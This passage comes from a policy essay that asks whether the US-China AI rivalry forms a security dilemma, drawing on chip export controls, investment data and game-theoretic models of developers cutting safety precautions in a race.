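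AI seems to help defenders who have good models and repair their software quickly, and to help attackers against everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools and have no standard way to check AI ones, while attackers can tolerate failures. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes poorly funded organisations with old systems that face stronger attackers but cannot adopt AI defences, and suggests that some states are in the same position. The rival with the better model becomes both harder to attack and better at attacking. Mosk's results look reassuring from Washington, but an official in Beijing would see American software getting safer with a tool that Chinese firms cannot use and that could also find flaws in those firms' own software. For the weaker side, this resembles the most severe of Jervis's four cases.

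A rival can estimate an autonomous drone's size, range and numbers, and can often see where its owner keeps it. But many military drones look the same as civilian ones, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. A drone's appearance also reveals little about its software. A photograph can't show whether the drone needs a human to choose its targets, or whether an update could enable a group of patrol drones to attack together. Public tests help somewhat, though the owner decides what to show. Meserole mentions one in which the Chinese navy tried out more than 50 drones.

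Autonomy does not clearly favour attackers in this case either. Kot cites a count of at least 30 countries whose air and missile defences can operate autonomously. A short-range drone that hits invading ships near the coast helps the defender, while one that can cross a sea and strike ports helps the attacker. Range, numbers and location probably affect the balance between attack and defence more than the AI on board. Outsiders can partly observe all three, so a drone is easier to judge than an AI model.

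### Why software is harder to count than missiles

A long-range missile has a distinctive shape and needs a launch site. Vaynman and Volpe note that in the 1970s American and Soviet missile silos lay underground at isolated ranges and looked nothing like the launch centres for civilian rockets. Heavy armour and large guns also set warships apart from merchant ships, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit them without inspections. The number of weapons was also informative, because a state with 200 missiles could do more damage than a state with 20.

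A model is a computer file, so its owner can copy it without a factory, and aerial surveillance can't detect the copies. Counting them would reveal little anyway, because a single file can run as thousands of agents if there are enough chips. Vaynman and Volpe expect any signs of military use to lie deep in the source code. Giving inspectors access to that code would expose much more than military use, since the same systems run throughout the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear plants pose a similar problem because they can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, but they are isolated enough for states to let inspectors in.

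Even complete access might not reveal what a model is for. Hickey gives the examples of a medical model that an army could adapt to sort battlefield casualties and a customer-service model that could analyse intelligence. Even the developer may not know in advance how a model could be used. Mosk reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find software flaws, and that the ability emerged as the model got better at reasoning about code and working on its own. A spy who stole the training plan would therefore have found no programme to build a cyber weapon.

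### What a rival can still learn

Governments can observe some of what they need to know about a rival's AI. Hickey considers computing power the most promising place to separate civilian from military AI. Its supply is also so concentrated that governments can estimate roughly how large a model a rival could train, which considerably reduces uncertainty about how powerful the rival's AI might be. Smuggled chips and algorithms that get more out of each chip make the estimate less reliable. Even an exact count would not show what the chips were running. Meserole saw markets as another source of information about capabilities and warned that cutting off trade would remove it. A Chinese company that orders from Nvidia is easier to track than one that buys smuggled chips.

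Much AI work is also public. Chinese companies release models that American officials can download and test, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Even the Chinese army publishes some of its purchases. Kot cites researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, who examined 343 of the army's AI contracts from 2020, in areas including autonomous vehicles, target recognition and electronic warfare. Such records make the race much less secret than people often suppose, but they are not always reassuring. Private technology companies made up about 61% of the known suppliers, which supports the American suspicion that civilian companies equip the army. But according to official Chinese figures for 2016, fewer than 3.5% of relevant civilian companies were involved in military development and production. Published work is therefore good evidence that some companies serve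 the army, but it is a poor guide to whether any particular company does. It also doesn't cover unreleased models or what an army does with an open model after downloading it.

Military doctrine also removes some of the doubt about intentions. China's 2017 national AI plan calls for "leapfrog developments" in military capability. The Pentagon has a strategy to connect the sensors of all its armed services and use AI to identify targets and recommend weapons. Since neither government hides its wish to use AI in war, neither has to wonder whether the other's AI effort has a military side. Doctrine is less useful for telling attack from defence, because a faster command network helps with both. A future leader can also rewrite the doctrine.

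Deployment can reveal more about immediate plans, at least for physical equipment. Drones gathered near a disputed coast are more alarming than the same drones in a warehouse. Cyber weapons give no such warning because their users hide them until an attack, and sometimes afterwards. Premise 1 therefore holds in a narrower form. The United States and China can each be fairly sure that the other's AI has military uses and roughly estimate how capable it is, but they cannot tell from the technology whether the other intends to attack.

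## Does one country's AI investment drive another's?

Premise 2 is that two governments that can't read each other's intentions will each respond to the other's investment in AI by investing in it too. AI spending has grown quickly in both the United States and China but, as with military budgets, that alone does not show that either is responding to the other, because both may simply expect AI to be worth the investment.

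### What would count as a reaction

Timing is the simplest evidence that one country is reacting to another, since a reaction follows the rival's move and wasn't already planned. Stated reasons also help if officials name the rival when they explain a decision. These reasons are weaker evidence when the speaker wants a bigger budget or lighter regulation and has learned that mentioning the rival works, so private remarks count for more than speeches. Matching is another sign, since a government that fears a particular capability should build the same thing or something to counter it. The best evidence is spending or sacrifice that commercial motives can't explain, such as a state paying for factories that private investors won't fund or forbidding its own companies to make profitable sales.

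Any one of these signs can mislead, but together they help show whether a government would have done less if its rival had stood still, as a security dilemma requires.

### From China's AI plan to the chip controls

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race began that year, according to journalist Yi-Ling Liu's Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wrote that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI then grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

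The American moves look like a reaction to the Chinese plan, since they followed it and the commission gave China as its reason. But commercial interests also played a part. Liu notes that industry insiders filled the commission, and that the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI lobbied for more military AI and then won large contracts.

China's AI ambitions did not depend on later American actions. At a study session in October 2018, four years before the American chip controls, Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

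In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the policy, traces the idea to researchers who wanted to limit computing power so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. Around 2021 and 2022 their concern narrowed to China, and officials began to fear what Beijing might do if it reached AGI first. Later rules went further, and in April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

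The export controls meet the hardest part of the test because they show Washington responding to China as a rival. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its stock of H20 chips, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), and a government that cared only about its companies' profits would not have imposed that cost. The boom in chatbots did not cause the first controls either, since they came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the controls were an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, so they are not evidence that Washington invested more at home in response.

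China retaliated by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. It also sped up its own production of chipmaking tools and, in May 2024, announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry (Werner, 2024, *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*). The fund fits the test well, since it came after the controls and paid for what Washington was withholding. However, it was the third round of state-led chip investment in a decade, so the controls may explain its size and urgency but not the policy of building a domestic chip industry, which is older.

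### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Chinese leaders feared falling behind in technology and worried that ChatGPT might weaken the Communist Party's ideological control, according to the political scientist Jinghan Zeng (2025) in *ChatGPT as a security threat*. The government therefore both regulated and promoted generative AI. Its 2023 Interim Measures encouraged home-grown algorithms, software and chips, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes.

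The timing and the matching suggest a reaction. But the second worry was about China's own citizens, and would have existed even if the United States had been friendly. Chinese companies also had reason to build chatbots simply because people wanted to use them.

Zeng argues that the alarm then spread back to the United States. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with the best American systems. Investors sold American technology shares, and commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment". President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", a remark that opens Turkel's *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*. However, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites later analysis suggesting that simply extrapolating existing trends would have predicted R1's performance.

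Some of what looked like the American response had already happened. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had revoked it on his first day in office, the day R1 came out, so DeepSeek can't have been the cause. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, one day later. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes that its backers justified it by the need to stay competitive, but a project of that size takes more than a day to plan. DeepSeek more plausibly influenced the chip controls. Several analysts argued at the time that its success was a reason to restrict China further, and the block on the H20 followed three months later.

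The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan's opening line, quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), places the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan called for less regulation, exports of American AI systems and support for open-weight models. The support for open-weight models could be a case of the United States matching China, because Chinese companies were best known for such models.

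Deregulation is harder to attribute to competition with China, because the industry had wanted it for years. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the Action Plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. These arguments are weak evidence that the companies feared China, since they supported policies the companies already wanted.

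In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" (quoted in a commentary from the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute). He has also said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". The government's spending and its stated reason both concern a military rival, so the strategy supports premise 2 better than the Action Plan does.

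### Whose money it is

Nobody publishes comparable accounts of AI investment for the two countries. The figures below come from different years and use different definitions, so only the large differences are informative.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **State support** | $52.7 billion for the chip industry under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | $47.5 billion chip fund announced in 2024, plus 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of AI investment announced by the state-owned Bank of China |
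| **Military AI** | $1.8 billion in the Pentagon's 2024 request; a broader estimate for 2020 was $5 billion | No published total |
| **Private investment** | $109.1 billion in 2024; $285.9 billion in the latest AI Index | $9.3 billion in 2024 |

The United States and China give chips similar amounts of state support, and both governments describe it as a matter of security. Private investment in AI is much larger in the United States than in China. Liu reports that Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. American private investment in AI is also more than 150 times the Pentagon's 2024 AI request, and it would still be many times larger if the military figure had grown tenfold since.

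CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The difference in computing power is larger than the difference in chip numbers because the American chips are better.

Fear of China probably explains little of the private spending. If China stopped developing AI, Google would still have to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the race to AGI as mainly a race between American companies. Many Chinese developers also face domestic rivals.

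Premise 2 therefore fits governments much better than companies. The two governments react to each other's AI, but often by restricting the rival, reducing their dependence on it or loosening rules at home. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as a "snowball effect". Such exchanges can make each side feel less safe even if they lead neither to spend more on AI.

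### Arms race or security dilemma?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that military competition in AI was real but not an arms race. He relied on the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 quantified the abnormal growth in military spending that an arms race implies. Military budgets had historically grown by 4% or 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 25%.

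American military AI spending was far below that level. Scharre used an estimate of $5 billion for 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Including private investment would make the total much larger, but most of that investment does not go into weapons.

The Pentagon's AI requests have since risen from $800 million to $1.8 billion, or about 31% a year before inflation, which is above Wallace's threshold. But Wallace measured whole military budgets, and a small item can grow that fast without affecting the total. A proper test for 2026 would also need Chinese figures that do not exist. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, say that arms-race dynamics in military AI are "already observable", citing the spread of battle-tested AI and an exchange of knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This evidence shows that armed forces are learning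 from recent wars, but not that Washington and Beijing are raising their spending because of each other.

Most specialists agree with Scharre about AI as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" because AI has so many civilian uses. Some accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI.

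Scharre thought "security dilemma" was a much better description. His main example was the speed of combat. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, once asked how the United States should respond if rivals let machines make decisions on their own and the machines decided faster, even if they decided badly. Each side might then hand over more control to keep up, and both would end up with wars that are harder to stop. The example explains how a spiral could start, but it is weaker evidence that one has started, because Work was describing a reaction to something that no rival had yet done.

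Some Chinese analysts also see a security dilemma. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao 2025), an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies Herz's concept to the United States and China. No global treaty or institution governs AI, each side is suspicious of the other, and both take protective measures that have not made anyone feel safer. Xiao says many in China see the export controls and the Action Plan as attempts to contain China and preserve American hegemony.

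That last point does not fit the strict definition well. If Washington wants hegemony, it is a greedy state and China's fear is correct. If it wants only to protect itself, the fear is a tragic mistake of the kind Butterfield described. Xiao's remedies, which include agreed red lines and cooperation on AI safety, make most sense if the second explanation is at least partly true.

### Profit, prestige and dominance

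The most developed alternative explanation is that American companies and their allies created the story of a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim make this argument in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a research paper on which Liu based the Transformer article. They describe how technology companies cited the Chinese threat when asking for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety tests for powerful models, opponents warned that it would let China take the lead. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* traces the same tactic back to the mid-2010s.

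Anthropic has called for stricter chip controls, while Nvidia wants to sell more chips, and each says its policy would help America win. Liu accepts that some people sincerely believe in the race. She also discloses that Transformer's main funder financed two research centres that she credits with shaping the Biden administration's approach.

A purely commercial explanation is hardest to reconcile with how senior Biden officials approached China. The news site Axios reported in January 2025 that they kept returning to China in private conversations and judged every move by whether it would stop China from getting ahead. They had less to gain from exaggerating in private than a company does in an advertisement. They may have been wrong about China, and industry may have helped persuade them, but they seem to have meant what they said.

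Prestige is a different motive. Drexel points out in *Promethean Rivalry* that neither Sputnik nor the Moon landing brought direct military or economic benefits, yet each became a symbol of the political system that had achieved it. The Action Plan itself promises that America will win the AI race as it won the space race. A government that invests for prestige is reacting to its rival, so premise 2 would hold. But a promise not to attack would not remove its reason to invest, because it is acting out of wounded pride rather than fear.

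Drexel recommends that the United States seek "decisive technical superiority" over China. Taken literally, that goal would make the United States a greedy state. But his reasoning is partly defensive. He doubts that Beijing would cooperate on safety and thinks a close contest would push both sides towards lower standards. His position resembles that of the states Jervis described, which believe they can be safe only if their rival is not. China would have good reason to resist such a policy whatever its motive.

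### Is China racing to AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh separates two claims that American politicians often combine. The first, that China competes in AI, is certainly true. The second, stronger claim is that China is racing to build superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. He writes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his judgement with approval.

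China's published plans support him. Its main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI also suggests a technology with many uses more than a superhuman mind. Prominent scientists also disagree with the American approach of adding more computing power to language models. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, believes that true general intelligence needs a body that can act in the physical world.

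However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A secret state programme would also not appear in a published plan, and Rendall and colleagues limit their conclusion to China's public behaviour. But a large programme would be hard to hide completely, because it would need an enormous share of the country's advanced chips. Liu reports no concerted government effort to pool computing power in this way.

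China's lack of hardware makes the evidence harder to interpret. Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI says that Chinese laboratories, with fewer advanced chips and less capital, would be unwise to rely entirely on scale. China's leaders may therefore be choosing not to race, or they may be unable to. Both explanations fit China's current behaviour, but only the second implies that it would start racing if chips became plentiful.

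### Selling chips to a rival

The US briefly tested this by loosening its limits on chip exports to China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of each sale. The H200 is several times as powerful as the H20, according to Yicai Global's *US Allows Nvidia to Sell H200 AI Chips to China*. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider each application for such exports separately instead of presuming that it would refuse them, though it still blocked Nvidia's best chips.

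Nvidia's H200 sales to China started slowly, partly because Chinese officials had reportedly been encouraging companies to use domestic chips, according to eNCA's January report *US allows Nvidia to send advanced AI chips to China with restrictions*. By May Washington had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba and Tencent, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that no chips had shipped. Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter ending on 25 October. Washington issued new export rules on 16 November. The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped but did not explain why, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

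Rendall and colleagues see the permission to sell as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. The decision is hard to reconcile with believing that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world, since computing power is America's greatest advantage. Some of Trump's officials do not believe this. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology, and thought it better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to develop its own.

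There were other reasons to sell. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months. Trump was also trying to preserve a trade truce with China, which had used its control of rare-earth minerals as leverage, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*. Meanwhile, members of Congress were pushing for tighter controls, with a bill that would make companies verify where their chips end up. American policy in 2026 came out of this domestic fight, and an observer in Beijing could have found evidence in it for almost any theory of American intentions.

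Beijing's hesitation suggests a security motive. A government set on reaching AGI first would presumably have bought every H200 it could get, but China's leaders seem to have worried more about depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. American controls had given them good reason to worry, and any Chinese official who had warned against relying on Nvidia could point to the November halt as proof.

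### Can a false belief start a real race?

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is not racing to superintelligence, American leaders who believe it is could cause the race they fear. In the stag hunt, if Washington raced because it wrongly believed that Beijing was racing, Beijing would then do better by racing too. The American belief would have become true, and each side could cite the other's behaviour as proof.

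Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of an AI race can itself create a security dilemma. The Manhattan Project is a partial precedent. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, several of its scientists later came to think that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven the hurried development of the atomic bomb.

However, Beijing will follow only if it thinks that being left behind would be very damaging. If Chinese leaders regard AGI as remote, or as one useful technology among many, an American rush to build it threatens them less and they can keep to their own plans. Werner therefore worries that when American companies tell Washington that superintelligence would be a permanent and decisive advantage, they may also convince Beijing.

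There is some evidence that American rhetoric is affecting China. The Action Plan came out in July 2025, while AI specialists were meeting in Shanghai. One Chinese participant said its opening line about global dominance made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. That is one person's account, and it is more about safety policy than spending. A shift towards a real race would show up more clearly in hardware. China's 4.6 million AI chips are spread among many companies. If the government began moving a large share of them into a single project, the race that Americans describe would have become real.

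## Why solvable AI risks can go unsolved in a race

A race can leave both countries less safe without any fighting. A developer in a hurry may release a system that fails badly or that people can't control, and the damage could cross borders. Rendall and colleagues treat the loss of human control as the only danger of an AI race that has no precedent in earlier arms races. If competition makes such accidents more likely, part of premise 3 is true even if no war breaks out.

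A race can leave these risks unsolved even if they are solvable. People often argue that they are, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He wrote that nobody yet knows how to control AI much smarter than people, but that this is "a solvable problem". He may be right, but a solution protects people only if developers find it and apply it before they release the system, even if it is expensive, delays the release or makes the system perform worse. Competition may make developers less willing to accept those drawbacks, and it leaves researchers less time to look for solutions nobody has found yet.

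### A race in which safety is always available

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of developers who have a remedy but may not use it. The paper appeared first as an Oxford technical report and in 2016 as a journal article. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which represents its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If the AI fails to do so, every team suffers a disaster.

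A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins with a safe AI, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

By assumption, any team in this model can choose a safety level of 1, which removes all the risk. Whether the leader does so depends on how close its rival is.

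Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3. Overtaking is worth almost 0.3 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth 0.1 on average, because it gives a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.2. The laggard therefore cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay in front.

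The leader and the laggard stop cutting safety when the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. Let Δ be the lead, *e* the enmity and *s* the leader's safety level. To overtake, the laggard must lower its safety level to *s* − Δ, which is also what winning would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the laggard, and the two values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader's safety level is therefore Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead exceeds the enmity, in which case the leader can take every precaution.

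In the example, dividing the lead of 0.2 by the enmity of 0.8 gives the leader a safety level of 0.25. The laggard could overtake only by cutting its own safety level to 0.05, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.05, the same as letting the leader win. The leader therefore stays in front, but with a 75% chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving enmity to 0.4 would raise the leader's safety level to 0.5.

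If both teams took every precaution, the leader would still win, and the value of the race would rise from 0.25 to 1 for the leader and from 0.05 to 0.2 for the laggard. But the laggard could then overtake by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8, which is worth far more to it than 0.2. Mutual restraint would therefore need enforcement, which states lack under anarchy. Without it, the teams skip precautions even though everyone knows how to make the AI safe, as premise 3 describes.

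The formula measures the lead as a fraction of the delay that full precautions would cause. If they delayed a model by a year, the American lead of about half a year would count as 0.5 and, with enmity at 0.8, would allow a safety level of about 0.63. If they delayed it by five years, the same lead would count as 0.1 and allow a safety level of 0.125. Nobody knows the real delay, so the formula can't estimate how dangerous the current competition is, but it can show which changes would help.

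### Whether it helps to know the rival's position

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

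Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's are the most careful, because they can't tell whether cutting precautions would change the result. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut precautions, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races. If capabilities vary widely, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so in the top row knowing both capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own. In the bottom row, where capabilities vary less and the teams are less hostile, knowing both is safer.

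When teams know one another's capabilities, adding teams makes a race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With enmity at 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. The real competition includes three leading American companies and dozens of Chinese developers, most of which can test one another's products.

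In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. The probability that a state wins depends on the two scores, *k*₁ and *k*₂, and on a number *m* that they call decisiveness:

Probability that state 1 wins = e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. If state 1's score is higher by 0.2, it has a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the higher-scoring state's chance of winning approaches 100%, and the safety formula approaches the one from the earlier model.

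More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in precautions raises a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In one calculation with an enmity of 0.9, open knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, because each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the protection.

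The atomic bomb has been used to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the United States and Britain were much surer that a bomb was feasible, and the United States went on to spend heavily on speed. It tested the bomb in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations had shown that this was very unlikely. The history fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which would have made it hurry anyway.

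Decisiveness should be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when success requires searching through untried ideas. Most new frontier models improve on earlier ones, which suggests that a race between rivals that know they are close would be decisive. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may still need ideas that nobody has had. In that case, a laboratory would gain much less than it expects by skipping a month of testing.

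*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race in which states can deploy a risky version of a technology now or wait until they understand it well enough to deploy it safely. A laggard waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile. A very hostile laggard within reach of the leader deploys the risky version, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. This contradicts the simpler formula, in which a larger lead never raises the risk. Export controls could make Beijing more reckless if they push China slightly further behind, but could make it give up the race if they push it much further behind.

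Stafford and colleagues also show that making a dangerous version of a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because states that would have avoided it may decide to use it. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the risk. A partial solution to the problem of controlling AI could similarly persuade a government to deploy systems it would otherwise have held back.

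### When restraint is in a country's interest

These models start with countries that are already competing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the RAND research organisation, examines when a country would choose to speed up. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. They have equal chances of being first if they choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, *c*, which covers dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*.

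Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.25 × 8 = 2, before subtracting the shared cost. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one country.

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the baseline pace** | 6 | 6 |
| **It accelerates alone** | 7 | 5 |
| **Only its rival accelerates** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both accelerate** | 5 | 3 |

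With a shared loss of 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared loss of 3, they are in a stag hunt, and each should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other will too. This is the same threshold as in Jervis's game with the original payoffs.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the race to superintelligence is of the second kind. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring decisive military power, the usual reason for racing, should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous.

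Cooperation is less likely to last in a race to AGI than in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the competition ends when one country reaches AGI. If that could happen next month, there may be no later round in which to punish a country that cheats. The threat of retaliation is therefore strongest while AGI still seems distant.

The RAND result also assumes that two racing countries cause no more danger than one, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge might be wrong. This assumption is why a country in their model always joins in once its rival accelerates. Suppose instead that the harm is 3 if one country accelerates and 6 if both do. A country whose rival is racing would then get 0 by joining in and 1 by holding back, so it should hold back. People who say that America must race because China will assume that a second racer adds little risk. That is plausible if the main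 danger is a single runaway system, since either country could build it, but less so if the danger comes from many separate accidents.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used expert surveys to assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which they allowed to be far worse than losing the race. If governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each has a selfish reason to pause. If they fear it less and are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome. In between, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard still prefers to race. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual pause is limited now but growing as people worry more about losing control.

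Governments act on the risk they perceive. Leaders who are confident that someone will solve the problems of AI control will put a low value on *c*, which makes accelerating their best choice in the model. Their optimism could leave the problems unsolved, even if they are right that a solution exists.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner saw the same danger but concluded that the United States should build a large lead and use some of it for safety. He expected AI systems to begin improving AI research themselves, perhaps producing superintelligence within about a year of AGI. Things could go wrong quickly in that period, and a country with a rival close behind could not risk stopping to fix them. *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essay, describes the lead he had in mind as years, not months. He also wanted much tighter security at the laboratories, because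 a rival that stole an American model would erase the lead.

The formula supports him in one respect, since a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. But the leader in the model starts with its lead, while a real country has to acquire one. A country that gets ahead by skipping precautions gives up the safety that the lead was supposed to provide. It can instead slow its rival with export controls, which need not affect its own precautions but may make the rival more hostile. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level remains at 0.5.

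Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and a failed test is useful only if the developer is willing to stop.

The best reply is that safety research depends on progress in AI. Experiments on weak models may reveal little about powerful ones, and capable models can do some of the research, so slowing AI development would slow safety work too. This weakens the argument from time, since a year of research with a better AI assistant may achieve more than two years without one. But laws and international agreements do not speed up as AI improves, and a developer must still decide to use its AI assistants for safety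 research. OpenAI once promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company did not keep the promise, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

They also doubt that a country can stay far enough ahead. Rivals can distil or steal the leader's models. On one five-level security scale, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state. A rival that expected to be dominated might also sabotage the leader's data centres.

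*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", Abiri's term for the related idea that a country should give up safety rules to get ahead. Giving up the rules makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules would have slowed developers considerably, and being ahead improves security by more than the missing rules reduce it.

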